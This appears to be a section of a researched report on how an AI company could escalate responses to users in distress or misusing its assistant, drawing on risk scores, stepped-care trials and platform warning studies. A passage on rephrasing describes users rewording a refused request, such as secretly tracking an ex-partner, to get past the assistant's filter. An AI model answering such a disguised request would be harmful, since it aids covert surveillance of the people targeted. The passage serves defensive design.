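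It is less clear what an AI company should do with that verdict. A hospital can follow NICE by offering a proper assessment to every patient who has harmed themselves. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't assess them all, so it needs a way to choose whom to respond to. The American research on safety planning also found that weak predictions can be worth acting on when the response is cheap.

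An account-level score can still help decide which conversations a reviewer reads first, or whether the assistant asks directly about suicide. It should not be enough on its own to bring in a relative or the police, because somebody needs to read what the user wrote before that happens. A low score should never be a reason to hold back help, because many of the patients who died had been outside the high-risk groups.

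It also helps to have the score measure the severity of the user's current state. In the severity-based approach that Teismann and colleagues describe, the clinician assesses how intense the person's suicidal thoughts are, whether there is a plan, and how close the person has come to acting. A serious and plausible threat then justifies care without a forecast of suicide. In the threshold rule, p becomes the probability that the user is in a crisis now, and B includes the benefit of helping someone who would have survived anyway. Teismann and colleagues acknowledge that most severely suicidal patients won't die in the near term, so severity alone is still a weak basis for drastic steps such as involuntary hospital treatment.

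### Safety summaries

A score reduces a user's history to one number, while a safety summary keeps a few sentences. At OpenAI, a model trained for safety reasoning writes these summaries, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT can use them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them separate from the memory that personalizes its replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary and how long it should influence replies. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time, but its announcement doesn't specify how long.

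A written note can preserve information that a risk score loses. Suppose a user writes on Tuesday that she has been saving up pills, and on Thursday that she has given them all to her sister. A classifier might well flag both messages and raise her score twice. A note recording both facts would show that the second message was good news.

A short note may also be better than giving the model the whole history. Moore and colleagues replayed real conversations to newer models and varied how much of the earlier exchange they included. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. The transcripts came from 18 people whose conversations had gone badly wrong, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the earlier messages that help a model recognize danger can apparently also make its reply worse. These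 results don't show that short notes avoid this problem, but OpenAI reports safer replies in its own tests after training ChatGPT to use such notes.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave the notes an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score is more worrying. It could mean that nearly every note has a small error, or that most are perfect and a few are badly wrong. If a note records a novelist's plot as her own plan to poison her husband, the next ambiguous message will look like confirmation. The first mistake then helps cause the second flag, which is worse than two flags that only overlap.

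One precaution would be to assess each new message before consulting the note, then combine that assessment with the note. The notes should also separate what the user wrote from what the model inferred.

### Whether to keep a record of distress

ChatGPT users have limited control over whether OpenAI keeps notes on their suicidal thoughts. They can open a temporary chat and turn personalization off, but according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, this does not disable safety features that may use limited context from earlier conversations. OpenAI may also keep a copy of the temporary chat for up to 30 days.

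A court can override a company's promise to delete conversations. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep consumer ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI had to comply while it fought the order. A record of when a person was in crisis would interest a divorce lawyer or an insurer as well as a newspaper, so the surest protection is not to create one.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from processing information about someone's mental health, a "special category" of data, unless a listed exception applies. A note that a user has talked about suicide very probably falls into this category. Explicit consent is one exception, but users must be able to withdraw it, which is hard to reconcile with a safety feature that they can't switch off. Another exception covers protecting someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally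 incapable of consenting, and most people in distress are capable. A third allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest, if EU or national law provides for it. The regulation also requires companies to collect no more data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. In the United States, the main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, generally covers doctors and insurers rather than consumer chatbots.

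A record kept to catch signs of risk may also cause the company to miss some, because some people will say less if they know the assistant will remember.

One reason for an assistant to remember signs of risk is that users can easily start a new chat. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another. Without any record of earlier chats, the assistant starts again from the base rate of risk among users and cannot tell that it has already given the same helpline number five times.

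A record also protects users who were never in danger. Once a reviewer has established that a user writes thrillers, a note saying so can spare her many later false alarms, since each new reviewer would otherwise start by suspecting her.

Some of the conflict may have a technical solution. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with the customer holding the encryption keys. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns only its type and severity. Anthropic, by contrast, requires data logs, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

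The system is for business customers, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that it does not extend to consumer ChatGPT plans. It would also be poorly suited to handling distress. A business that gets an alert can look into it and send OpenAI the context, but a person in crisis has no compliance team to do this. Without that context, a reviewer who sees only a category and a severity can't tell whether the user was quoting a song lyric or describing a plan. That information could be enough for automated steps such as showing a helpline, but not for deciding to contact someone's family.

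Akpinar and colleagues suggest avoiding part of the problem by monitoring the chatbot's replies instead of the user's messages. A company can then find out, without keeping a file on anyone's mental health, that its model keeps encouraging dependence. This helps the company fix the model, but not recognize a particular person in immediate danger.

The argument for a short-lived record is much stronger than for a lasting one. Context from the past few weeks can change how the assistant should interpret today's message, but a two-year-old flag adds little to an already poor forecast. A reasonable design would let each note expire unless a new signal renews it, and would bar its use for any purpose other than safety, such as advertising. Users should also be able to see the note, at least once the immediate danger has passed, so that they can correct misunderstandings. A novelist, for example,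 could explain that a question about poison was for a book.

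## What clinical stepped care shows

Clinics that treat depression also have to judge from repeated, imperfect measurements when a mild response is no longer enough. Many use stepped care, which researchers have tested in randomized trials. The trials support some parts of stepped care much better than others, and they took place under conditions an AI company can seldom reproduce.

### How NHS Talking Therapies works

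NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for depression and anxiety disorders, has two levels of treatment. The lower level is guided self-help, in which patients learn coping skills in up to eight half-hour sessions, as Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021) explain in *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*. The higher level is psychotherapy, with up to 20 one-hour sessions.

A trained clinician should first assess every patient, according to NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2018). The clinician identifies the main problem, because the recommended treatment depends on it. Clinicians generally offer the least intrusive treatment first, but only if there is evidence that it works for that problem. People with post-traumatic stress disorder, social anxiety disorder or more severe depression go straight to psychotherapy.

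Patients fill in the same questionnaires at every session. The one for depression, the PHQ-9, has nine questions and a maximum score of 27. A score of 10 or more counts as a clinical case, and a change of at least 6 points counts as reliable, meaning it is probably larger than the ordinary variation in people's answers. Therapy services used to measure patients only at the start and end of treatment, which made their results look better than they were, because people who left without giving a final score tended to have done worse. Now that patients give a score at every session, the service can use the latest one if they leave early, and it has outcome data for 98.5% of patients who have a course of treatment.

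Clinicians and their supervisors review the scores on a schedule. They move a patient up if the patient hasn't improved, down if a less intensive treatment would now be more suitable, and out if the patient needs a different service or none. Someone who still counts as a clinical case after guided self-help should get at least one full course of psychotherapy within the same episode of care.

The service deals with suicide risk separately. NHS England follows the NICE guideline on self-harm in telling clinicians to agree a safety plan with every patient and not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk. Among people in contact with mental health services who died by suicide, clinicians had rated four in five as low risk at the last contact. That figure may be high partly because clinicians rate so many patients as low risk. People at acute risk of suicide are outside the service's remit,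 so its results come from patients in much less danger than the users an AI company worries about most.

### Whether it helps to start low

*Stepped care treatment delivery for depression* (van Straten, Hill and colleagues, 2015) combined ten randomized trials with 4,580 patients. After six months, patients in stepped care were 0.34 standard deviations less depressed than patients in usual care. With an effect of that size, the average stepped-care patient would be less depressed than about 63% of the patients in usual care.

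The ten trials support starting with lighter treatment less strongly than they appear to, because only two of them moved patients from lighter treatments to heavier ones. Seven of the other eight used a programme in which a dedicated team offered problem-solving therapy or antidepressants, checked progress at set times, and changed or added treatment for patients who had not improved enough. All ten had scheduled reviews that decided what came next, so the benefit may come more from those reviews, or from the extra attention, than from the order of the treatments. The comparison with usual care also can't show whether patients would have done better going straight to psychotherapy. Van Straten and colleagues concluded that there was only limited evidence for making stepped care the dominant model.

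The main alternative is stratified care, which uses the first assessment to predict who will do badly and gives those patients intensive treatment from the start. Delgadillo and colleagues compared the two approaches in four English services by randomly assigning 30 clinicians, who assessed 951 patients, to use one or the other. In the stratified group, an algorithm estimated each patient's chance of full recovery from questionnaire scores, personality traits, employment and ethnicity. It recommended psychotherapy for patients with poor prospects, and the clinician and patient made the final choice together.

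Among patients who started with clinical levels of depression, 52.3% recovered in the stratified group and 45.1% in the stepped group. Stratified care cost about £105 more per patient. Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that the higher recovery rate could be due to more people getting the stronger treatment, since 57% of the stratified group had psychotherapy, compared with 29% of the stepped group. Better matching may not be the reason. The researchers had expected the most complex cases to gain most, but the difference for those patients was not statistically significant, while simpler cases clearly did better with stratified care.

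Patients in the stepped group also seldom moved up. Of the 289 who started on low-intensity treatment, only 28 went on to psychotherapy. Some of the others had recovered and some had dropped out, but more than half of the group's depressed patients did not recover. Stepped care relies on moving patients up to correct a starting level that was too low. A report by Delgadillo, Gellatly and Stephenson-Bellwood also cites evidence that services do not consistently do this when treatment isn't helping.

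### Alerts for patients who are not improving

Therapists are poor at noticing when patients get worse during treatment, according to research cited in *Renewed Feedback-Informed Group Treatment for Patients with Anxiety and Depressive Disorders*. Software can alert therapists to these patients. *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) tested such alerts with 77 therapists and 2,233 patients across eight NHS organizations.

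The software used records of earlier patients who had started with equally severe symptoms to estimate the range that should contain 80% of their scores at each session. If a new patient's score rose above that range, the therapist saw a red signal that the patient was "not on track". The therapist then discussed possible obstacles with the patient, took the case to a supervisor, made a plan, and used later scores to check whether the plan was working. Therapists in the control group saw graphs of the scores without the range or the signal.

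Among patients who were not on track, those whose therapists got the alerts finished about one point lower on the PHQ-9 than the control group, but they were not significantly more likely to improve reliably. The alerts did more to stop patients getting worse, since the odds of reliable deterioration were 1.73 times as high in the control group.

Other research on feedback is mixed. *Feedback from Outcome Measures and Treatment Effectiveness, Treatment Efficiency, and Collaborative Practice*, a 2016 review, found that in 73% of the studies that examined patients who were not on track, those patients did better on at least one outcome with feedback. This is a lenient test because a study with several outcomes has several chances to pass it. Delgadillo and colleagues cite some studies that found no particular benefit for these patients, and one in which feedback may have made things worse for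 some people with personality disorders.

They also note that collecting scores alone has not improved outcomes. An AI company is in much the same position if it keeps a risk score without specifying how to respond to it, as the Raines allege OpenAI did.

If the 80% range is accurate, about one comparable patient in ten will score above it at any given session, so many alerts will concern people who would have recovered anyway. A clinic can accept that because an alert leads only to a conversation, but there would be far too many false alarms if each alert meant telling a relative.

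### Stepped care for suicidal patients

Asarnow, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Stepped-Care for Reducing Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm in Youth*, studied 301 people aged 12 to 24 with recent suicidal behaviour or thoughts, or a history of self-harm combined with depression. All of them belonged to a health system that was improving its screening and treatment under a model called Zero Suicide. About half, chosen at random, also got a stepped programme based on dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for managing intense emotions. Sheppler, Edelmann and colleagues (2022), in *Stepped Care for Suicide Prevention in Teens and Young Adults*, had set out its levels in advance:

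| Level | Who enters | What the programme offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or self-injury in the past three months, and a PHQ-9 score below 10 | Monthly contact with a care manager, a safety plan, online therapy and skills videos |
| 2 | A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, or passive suicidal thoughts without intent or a plan in the past three months | Everything in level 1, plus 18 group sessions |
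| 3 | In the past three months, a suicide attempt, active suicidal thoughts with intent or a plan, or repeated self-injury | Everything in level 2, plus 10 individual sessions |

Each level includes everything below it, so moving up doesn't take any help away. Under the protocol, young people in imminent danger went to emergency services and returned to the programme once outpatient care was safe. A lasting rise in symptoms led to a new assessment and possibly a higher level. After six months the programme reduced its support to monthly contact, or every other month for people at low risk, and returned to monthly contact if risk rose again.

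Even these detailed criteria have gaps. A young person with a PHQ-9 score of 8, one recent episode of self-injury and no suicidal thoughts fits none of the three levels. A care manager can use judgement, but software following the same criteria needs a default.

Over 12 months, 8.09% of the stepped group and 9.59% of the comparison group attempted suicide, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about a dozen people in each group made an attempt, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The risk of any self-harm, with or without suicidal intent, was 54% lower in the stepped group, and depression was lower too. UCLA Health's *Tailored treatment approach shows promise for reducing suicide and self-harm risk* reports that both groups had fewer attempts than expected, and treats this as support for Zero Suicide. The trial can't confirm that because it had no group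 outside Zero Suicide.

The trial is also weak evidence about escalation, because 96% of the stepped group received care at their original level, so it mostly tested the initial sorting. PCORI, an American funder of health research, describes a much larger trial comparing stepped care with Zero Suicide in 9,800 teenagers.

The sorting conflicts less than it appears to with NHS England's guidance against such sorting. The levels depend mainly on recent thoughts and behaviour, which describe a person's current state, and even the lowest level brings a safety plan and regular contact. The British objection would be stronger if a low rating meant no help.

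Mild steps are not always harmless. The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial, listed on NIH Collaboratory's *UH3 Project* page, offered some at-risk adults care management and others training in dialectical behaviour therapy skills. Care management did not reduce suicide risk, and risk was higher among those offered the training. Designers therefore can't assume that coping exercises are safe for an assistant to teach suicidal users just because the exercises are gentle. *Beyond Risk Prediction*, a 2026 review that favours stepped care, describes the shortage of easy-to-deliver suicide prevention methods as a major barrier to it.

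### Rules an assistant could borrow

An escalation policy should track how a user responds to each step as well as how severe the risk is. A patient whose PHQ-9 score falls from 24 to 14 is still ill, but the treatment seems to be working. Another whose score stays at 12 is less ill but isn't improving. A rule based only on a cut-off of 10 would move both patients to more intensive treatment, while a rule based on improvement would move only the second. Clinical trials have used both kinds of rule. In one example from *Statistical design and analysis in trials of proportionate interventions*, the first step lasted eight weeks and the test was whether symptoms had halved.

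An AI company can apply a response rule only if it records what the assistant last tried and what happened next. If a user at serious risk is growing calmer during the conversation, the assistant should usually continue what is helping.

Reported improvement can be misleading, though. NHS England warns that a patient with PTSD may report fewer intrusive memories only because she is avoiding whatever brings them back, so the therapist has to check for avoidance. Similarly, a user who stops mentioning suicide after seeing a crisis banner may only have learned which words trigger it.

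Each step also needs a time limit. Seekles, van Straten and colleagues (2011), in *Stepped care treatment for depression and anxiety in primary care*, used a four-step programme that began with watchful waiting and reassessed patients every eight weeks. Two failed steps would take 16 weeks, which is far too long for someone in crisis. An assistant's limit should be measured in messages or hours. For example, the assistant could be required to try another step or pass the conversation to a reviewer after two attempts at the same step bring no change. Few patients moved up in the English trial, which suggests that leaving the decision to someone's initiative is risky. The alert trial suggests that an automatic prompt helps.

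Some users should start on a high step. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* recommends a high first step for people with severe or high-risk depressive episodes, which fits the exception for a grave first signal. The English rule for PTSD adds a second reason to skip the mild step, since it may be known not to work for a particular problem, however calm the person seems. For instance, a user who confides a delusion may need something other than a suicide helpline from the start.

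### Whether the clinic's conditions carry over

People go to a clinic to get treatment. Clinicians in NHS Talking Therapies explain confidentiality and offer a choice of therapies where they can, partly because patients who get the treatment they prefer tend to do better. In the American trial, the young people and the parents of minors signed consent forms. Someone who mentions wanting to die while asking for help with an essay has neither sought treatment nor consented to it. The assistant can partly make up for this by asking whether the user wants to talk and what kind of help they would accept. Steps taken without the user's agreement need a separate justification, because these trials tested care that patients had accepted.

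Consent also affects what counts as a failed step. A patient who doesn't respond to guided self-help has usually done at least some of it, but a user who saw a helpline number and never called hasn't tried the step at all. If she didn't call because she dreads speaking to a stranger on the phone, a text service would be a better next offer than anything more severe. An assistant should therefore ask what happened before it treats an earlier offer as a failure.

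Diagnosis is harder to replace. NHS England cautions that most people referred to its service have raised scores for depression or anxiety, and these scores don't establish which condition they have. In the stratified care trial, telephone assessments took about 40 minutes, and no AI company could do that for everyone it flags. NHS Talking Therapies gets more than a million referrals a year, while OpenAI's estimate implies that more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent every week. An assistant therefore can't match treatments to disorders as a clinic does. It can still act on a stated intention, a plan and a method within reach without a diagnosis, so moving someone directly to a high step is easier to apply to assistants than most of stepped care.

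A clinic asks everyone the same questions at regular intervals, whereas a classifier has only what the user happens to write. An assistant could also ask a few fixed questions, and software might do this more consistently than people. *Using routine outcome measures as clinical process tools* (Faija, 2022) analysed recorded telephone sessions with 11 patients and 11 practitioners and found that the wording of the questionnaires varied. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, covers the past two weeks, so it can't track a change over one night. People's honesty also depends on what their answers lead to. In a clinic, a high score usually brings more treatment. If a high score on an assistant's questions brings a restricted account or a call to a parent, users will soon learn to score low.

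Users who stop responding are a further problem. NHS England expects services to act on worrying answers even if the patient then misses the appointment. A user who closes a chat has no appointment to miss, and the company can't tell whether they are safe. Counting these users as recovered would be a mistake, because patients with missing scores tended to have done worse.

The last difference is control over the next step. A clinic can move a patient to one of its own therapists, although there may be a wait, and it will see the scores from the new treatment. An AI company can give a user a helpline number, but it doesn't run the helpline and may never learn whether anyone answered. Without that information, it can't tell a user who needs a stronger step from one who is already getting help. The company does control the assistant's replies and the user's access to it, but none of these trials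 tested such steps.

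## Warnings

An AI company controls its warnings completely, and each one costs almost nothing to send. Social media companies have sent millions of warnings, and researchers have tested a few in randomized experiments.

### Four messages with one name

People use "warning" for at least four kinds of message. Only the first two in the table below are strictly warnings, but a designer who asks for "a warning" may need one of the others.

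| Message | Invented example | Whom it may help |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a rule | "We don't allow requests for help tracking someone in secret." | Someone who didn't know the rule |
| Notice of a consequence | "If you ask again, we may suspend your account." | Someone weighing whether to carry on |
| Prompt to reconsider | "Do you want to look at this again before you send it?" | Someone acting in anger or haste |
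| Offer of help | "That sounds very hard. Would you like to talk to someone tonight?" | Someone in distress |

The first three suit misuse, each for a different kind of user. They do little about a person who has planned an attack for weeks, so the company should skip them when the first signal is very serious. Meta and YouTube also can close an account without warning for the most serious violations.

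An offer of help suits a user in distress. Citing a rule would usually be inaccurate, since wanting to die breaks no rule. If a suicidal user asks for a method, the assistant can decline because it doesn't want her to get hurt, without mentioning policy. Warning her of a consequence is worse, because it threatens to take away something she may be relying on.

If the company might alert a relative or a trusted contact about a distressed user, it should tell users before they confide in the assistant. Some will say less as a result, but otherwise they may first learn about the policy from the person who was alerted.

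### Why the platforms' success rates prove little

In 2019, YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* reported that 94% of those who got a first strike never got a second, and presented this as proof that the system worked. YouTube then added a one-time warning before the first strike. Its *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* later reported that more than 80% of warned creators never broke the rules again.

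Meta's vice president of content policy, Monika Bickert, similarly wrote in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not violate the rules again within 60 days. Meta used this finding to support a milder system that typically restricts an account only from the seventh violation.

Neither company compared warned users with similar users who got no warning. By YouTube's count, 98% of its users never break the guidelines, so many people who commit one violation might never have committed another, even without a warning. Some warned users will have stopped posting or left, and others will have broken the rules again without getting caught.

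Undetected violations alone can make warnings look effective. Suppose a platform warns 1,000 people, they all ignore the warning and break the rule exactly once more, and the platform catches one violation in five. It will find 200 repeat offenders and could report that 80% of the people it warned never offended again.

"Never" is also imprecise, since someone warned last week has had only a week to reoffend. Meta's 60-day limit avoids that problem. But even if warnings explained all of Meta's 80%, the figure wouldn't show that starting restrictions at the seventh violation is better than starting at the third. Bickert attributes that choice to Meta's own analysis and gives no results for other thresholds.

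To measure what a warning does, somebody has to withhold it from a random group of people who would otherwise have received one.

### Two experiments on Twitter

In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested warnings of a consequence. In the summer of 2020 they monitored several thousand recently created Twitter accounts that had posted hateful language, and waited for Twitter to suspend some of them. They selected 4,327 followers of 27 suspended accounts, all of whom had used a hateful term in at least 3% of their recent tweets.

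The researchers randomly assigned the followers to a control group or to one of six warnings. Each warning was a single public tweet telling the user that Twitter had suspended an account they followed, and that they could lose their own account for using hateful language. Over the next week, the share of hateful tweets among warned users fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7%, a reduction of about a tenth. These users posted about eight tweets a day, so the warning prevented less than half a hateful tweet per person that week. The researchers did not find a longer-term effect.

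The most polite warning, which began by acknowledging the user's right to free expression, cut hateful language by 15% to 20%, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings may reduce hate speech on Twitter, new study finds* (2021). But the differences between the six versions were too small to be sure that politeness was the reason. The two messages that stressed the consequences of losing the account had the least effect, and the researchers could not distinguish either effect from zero. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language rather than fear a penalty.

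The result may not carry over well to an AI assistant. The researchers sent the warnings from their own small accounts. These warnings did not provoke a backlash, but official ones might, or they could work better. The warnings also mentioned a recent penalty against someone the user followed, but people use a chatbot alone and never see anyone else lose an account.

In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, who all worked at Twitter at the time, tested a prompt asking users to reconsider offensive replies. For six weeks in early 2021, Twitter's software looked for such replies before users posted them. The experiment included 219,052 users, and a randomly chosen half saw the prompt, which let them edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway.

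Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, edited 22% and abandoned 9%. Over the six weeks, people in the prompted group posted an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the control group. They posted about as many replies overall as the control group, so the prompt did not simply drive them away. It also seems to have influenced what they wrote later, because 12.9% fewer people in the prompted group wrote a fifth offensive reply.

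Meta tried something similar in 2023. Over 12 weeks it showed notices on more than 100 million posts that it thought might break its rules, and Meta reports that users deleted the post more than 20% of the time. Unlike the results of the Twitter experiment, that figure doesn't show what people posted afterwards.

Prompts that ask people to reconsider a tweet before posting it reach them in the middle of an argument, when a pause is most likely to help. Someone who asks an assistant at two in the morning how to get back at an ex-partner may be in a similar state. But a tweet does its damage once the user posts it, whereas a request to an assistant does little harm until the assistant answers. Because the assistant can refuse, a warning has less harm left to prevent.

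### A warning in a search box

A private search for forbidden material is closer to what happens on an AI assistant. From February 2021, Pornhub showed a warning to people in the United Kingdom whose search terms suggested that they were looking for sexual images of children. The warning explained that such material was illegal and directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. From March 2022, a chatbot with scripted answers appeared alongside the warning.

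Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that the share of searches triggering the warning fell between July 2021 and August 2023. They also compared three Julys:

| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered the warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning, with the chatbot switched off | 0.088% |

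A fall followed by a partial rise is weak evidence that the chatbot deterred people, because the Julys were a year apart and the wording of the warning had changed twice shortly before the last July. The researchers had no data from before the warning began, so they couldn't measure the effect of the warning itself.

They also report that 82% of the sessions that triggered the warning triggered it only once, and they read this as a sign that people desisted. The figure has the same flaw as YouTube's 94%. The data also tracked browser sessions rather than people, so a man who came back in a private window would count as somebody new. If he left Pornhub to search another site, he would count as having desisted.

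Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information, or about one for every 1,700 appearances. Users clicked through to the Stop It Now website 490 times, and the charity behind the service linked 68 calls and chats to the warning or the chatbot. Even this low uptake may justify a step that takes so few resources.

### Clearing a first strike

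Meta lets some users remove a first strike by completing a short course on the rule they broke. YouTube has a similar option, and the warning expires 90 days after the training if the user does not break the same rule again. On Facebook, a creator who commits a second violation within a year gets a warning that they cannot remove by taking a course, according to Facebook's *Helping creators avoid unintentional mistakes*. The most serious violations don't qualify for Meta's course.

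Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) gives figures for about three months in early 2025:

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible users who opened the notice | over 7.1 million | over 730,000 |
| Started the course | over 2.6 million | over 340,000 |
| Finished it and cleared the strike | over 2.1 million | over 290,000 |

Most people who start the course finish it, but on Facebook they are only about 30% of those who opened the notice. Meta's report doesn't say how many of them broke a rule again. Meta's earlier announcement, *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies* (2024), described the feature as part of a shift from punishing people to explaining its rules. Meta said that people who had cleared a strike became less likely to break the same rule again, and that the share of people who felt they understood its policies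 and enforcement had risen by 15%. People who choose to take a course are probably already more willing to follow the rules, so the comparison can't show that the course changed them.

The survey attached to the course is more useful. Nearly half of the Facebook users who answered it said they hadn't known the rule, which is a good argument for telling people about a rule before punishing them. More than 35% said that Meta had misunderstood their post. Some of them were surely wrong, but they could choose between appealing and taking the course, and the course may well have looked quicker. A company that offers both should therefore check some of the strikes that users clear by taking the course, because otherwise its records won't show which of those strikes were mistakes.

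An AI company could borrow the course for minor misuse. It would be a poor fit for the novelist with the poisoning plot, who needs a way to explain her book rather than a lesson about poison, and it would be absurd for someone in distress.

### Evidence from AI assistants

Studies published in 2025 and 2026 do not appear to cover what users do after an AI assistant warns them that they may have broken its rules. The closest research is on other kinds of chatbot messages, and it gives some reason for caution.

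Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no banner, but they were about as convinced that they were right and no more willing to repair the relationship.

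In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged problems such as flattery or overconfidence in the chatbot's answers. After two weeks, nearly all reported being more aware of the risks, but this did not necessarily lead to visible changes in behaviour.

The warnings in both studies were about the chatbot rather than participants' conduct, and they didn't threaten a penalty, so warnings about breaking rules might work better. Still, if users say in a survey that they understood a warning, a company shouldn't treat that as evidence that the warning worked.

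Wording probably matters too. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of chatbot refusals, found that the way the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's judgments of how it ought to behave, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. A clumsy refusal may therefore annoy people whether or not their request was innocent.

### When the warning comes again

Warnings become less effective when repeated. On Twitter, users abandoned 11% of their replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later prompt. Katsaros and colleagues grouped users by the total number of prompts they received, and every group reacted in much the same way to the first one, so the decline was not just because the most offensive users received the most prompts. On Pornhub, the effect of the warning and chatbot faded most noticeably after the first three months, although some of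 the later sessions counted as "new" must have belonged to people who had seen the message before.

Both teams suggest changing the message from time to time to keep it fresh. That makes sense for a platform with only one message to send, but an escalation policy has other steps. It is also unclear whether a second warning adds anything to a first. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) lists this among the questions with little evidence.

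A sensible default for misuse would be to notify the user once of the rule and once of the consequence. After that, the company should either apply the consequence or decide that the flags are false alarms and stop sending notices, because users who keep seeing the same threat learn that it is empty.

### When the user rephrases

A warning can also teach people to hide what triggered it. Katsaros and colleagues examined 100 tweets that users had edited after a prompt. Users had made 37 of them less offensive and 3 more offensive. The other 60 were as offensive as before, including 18 in which the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The same software triggered the prompts and counted the offensive replies, so if it missed the disguised words, part of the 6.4% reduction came from concealment rather than less offensive language.

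This is a bigger problem for an AI assistant, because a reworded request may get an answer that the original did not, whereas everyone can still read an insult with an asterisk in it. Suppose a man asks how to track his ex-partner's phone without her knowing, and the assistant tells him the rule against it. Ten minutes later he asks how a parent could track a child's phone. On its own, that is an ordinary question that many parents ask.

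The notice should therefore name the purpose the company forbids, secretly tracking someone, rather than the words that set off the filter. The assistant also needs to read the second question in light of the first. The user may really have a child, so the assistant could still explain tracking methods that the phone's owner can see and leave out the hidden ones.

People in distress may also rephrase, to avoid a crisis banner, and the assistant then has less chance of noticing when they get worse.

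### When a warning sounds like an accusation

Some people who contacted Stop It Now after the Pornhub warning were panicked. They had typically seen a single warning, and several feared that they were on a watch list or would go to prison. Others were angry and wanted the helpline to remove the message. Scanlan and colleagues had only brief notes on these calls, and some callers may have had good reason to be afraid. But the calls show how much people can read into a short automated notice.

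No experiment seems to have tested this with suicidal users, and one would be hard to run ethically. But a woman might tell an assistant that she has been cutting herself, ask how to hide the scars at work, and get a notice that her message may violate the company's usage policies. She was already ashamed, and now it would seem to her that she had done something wrong as well. Next time, she would probably leave out the cutting and ask only about long-sleeved shirts.

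The software should never send the same notice for self-harm as for misuse. When it can't tell which kind of risk it has found, the first message should not mention the rules. The company can't take back an accusation, but it can send a notice of the rule later if the user's reply points to misuse.

A person who has broken a serious rule may also be in danger. Scanlan and colleagues suggest adding a service such as Samaritans, a British crisis helpline, to the Pornhub warning page, because some people who see it might be more willing to accept help for depression or suicidal feelings. An AI company could do the same in its misuse notices, particularly the one telling users that they are about to lose their accounts.

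## Changed replies, pauses and ended conversations

An assistant can go beyond a warning by changing its replies or by no longer replying. Software can take these steps within seconds, so they are often the first response a user in danger gets. They can also do harm, because someone who has just admitted to wanting to die may see a more careful reply as colder.

### From closer attention to a full stop

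The table orders the steps by how far each one interrupts the exchange.

| Step | What the user notices | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closer attention | Usually nothing | The assistant reads danger into innocent remarks |
| Direct question about safety | A plain question about suicide or violence | It sounds scripted, or the answer changes nothing |
| Withholding details that were harmless earlier | Part of an answer is missing | The user doesn't know why and looks elsewhere |
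| Switching to another model | The tone may change | The new model lacks the context |
| Break reminder | A suggestion to stop for a while | It arrives just as the user confides something |
| Enforced pause | No replies for a time | The user is alone at the worst moment |
| Ending the conversation | No way to continue that conversation | The user starts again and hides more |

Closer attention means reading each new message in light of earlier ones. If the suspicion is wrong, this does the user almost no harm, provided the assistant doesn't mention the suspicion.

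Asking the user directly about suicide has little additional downside. In clinical settings, asking does not bring on suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, according to research cited by Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, though many people avoid asking for fear of planting the idea. The user's answer is also better evidence about risk than another flag from the same classifier. A novelist, for example, can clear up a misunderstanding in one sentence. A "no" is weaker evidence than a "yes", though, because many people hide suicidal thoughts.

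An assistant can switch to a more capable model, as OpenAI planned for the most distressing conversations, and the new model can start fresh from a short summary. But if the voice suddenly changes while a user is confiding in the assistant, the user could feel passed to an official, so the new model should at least continue from where the old one stopped.

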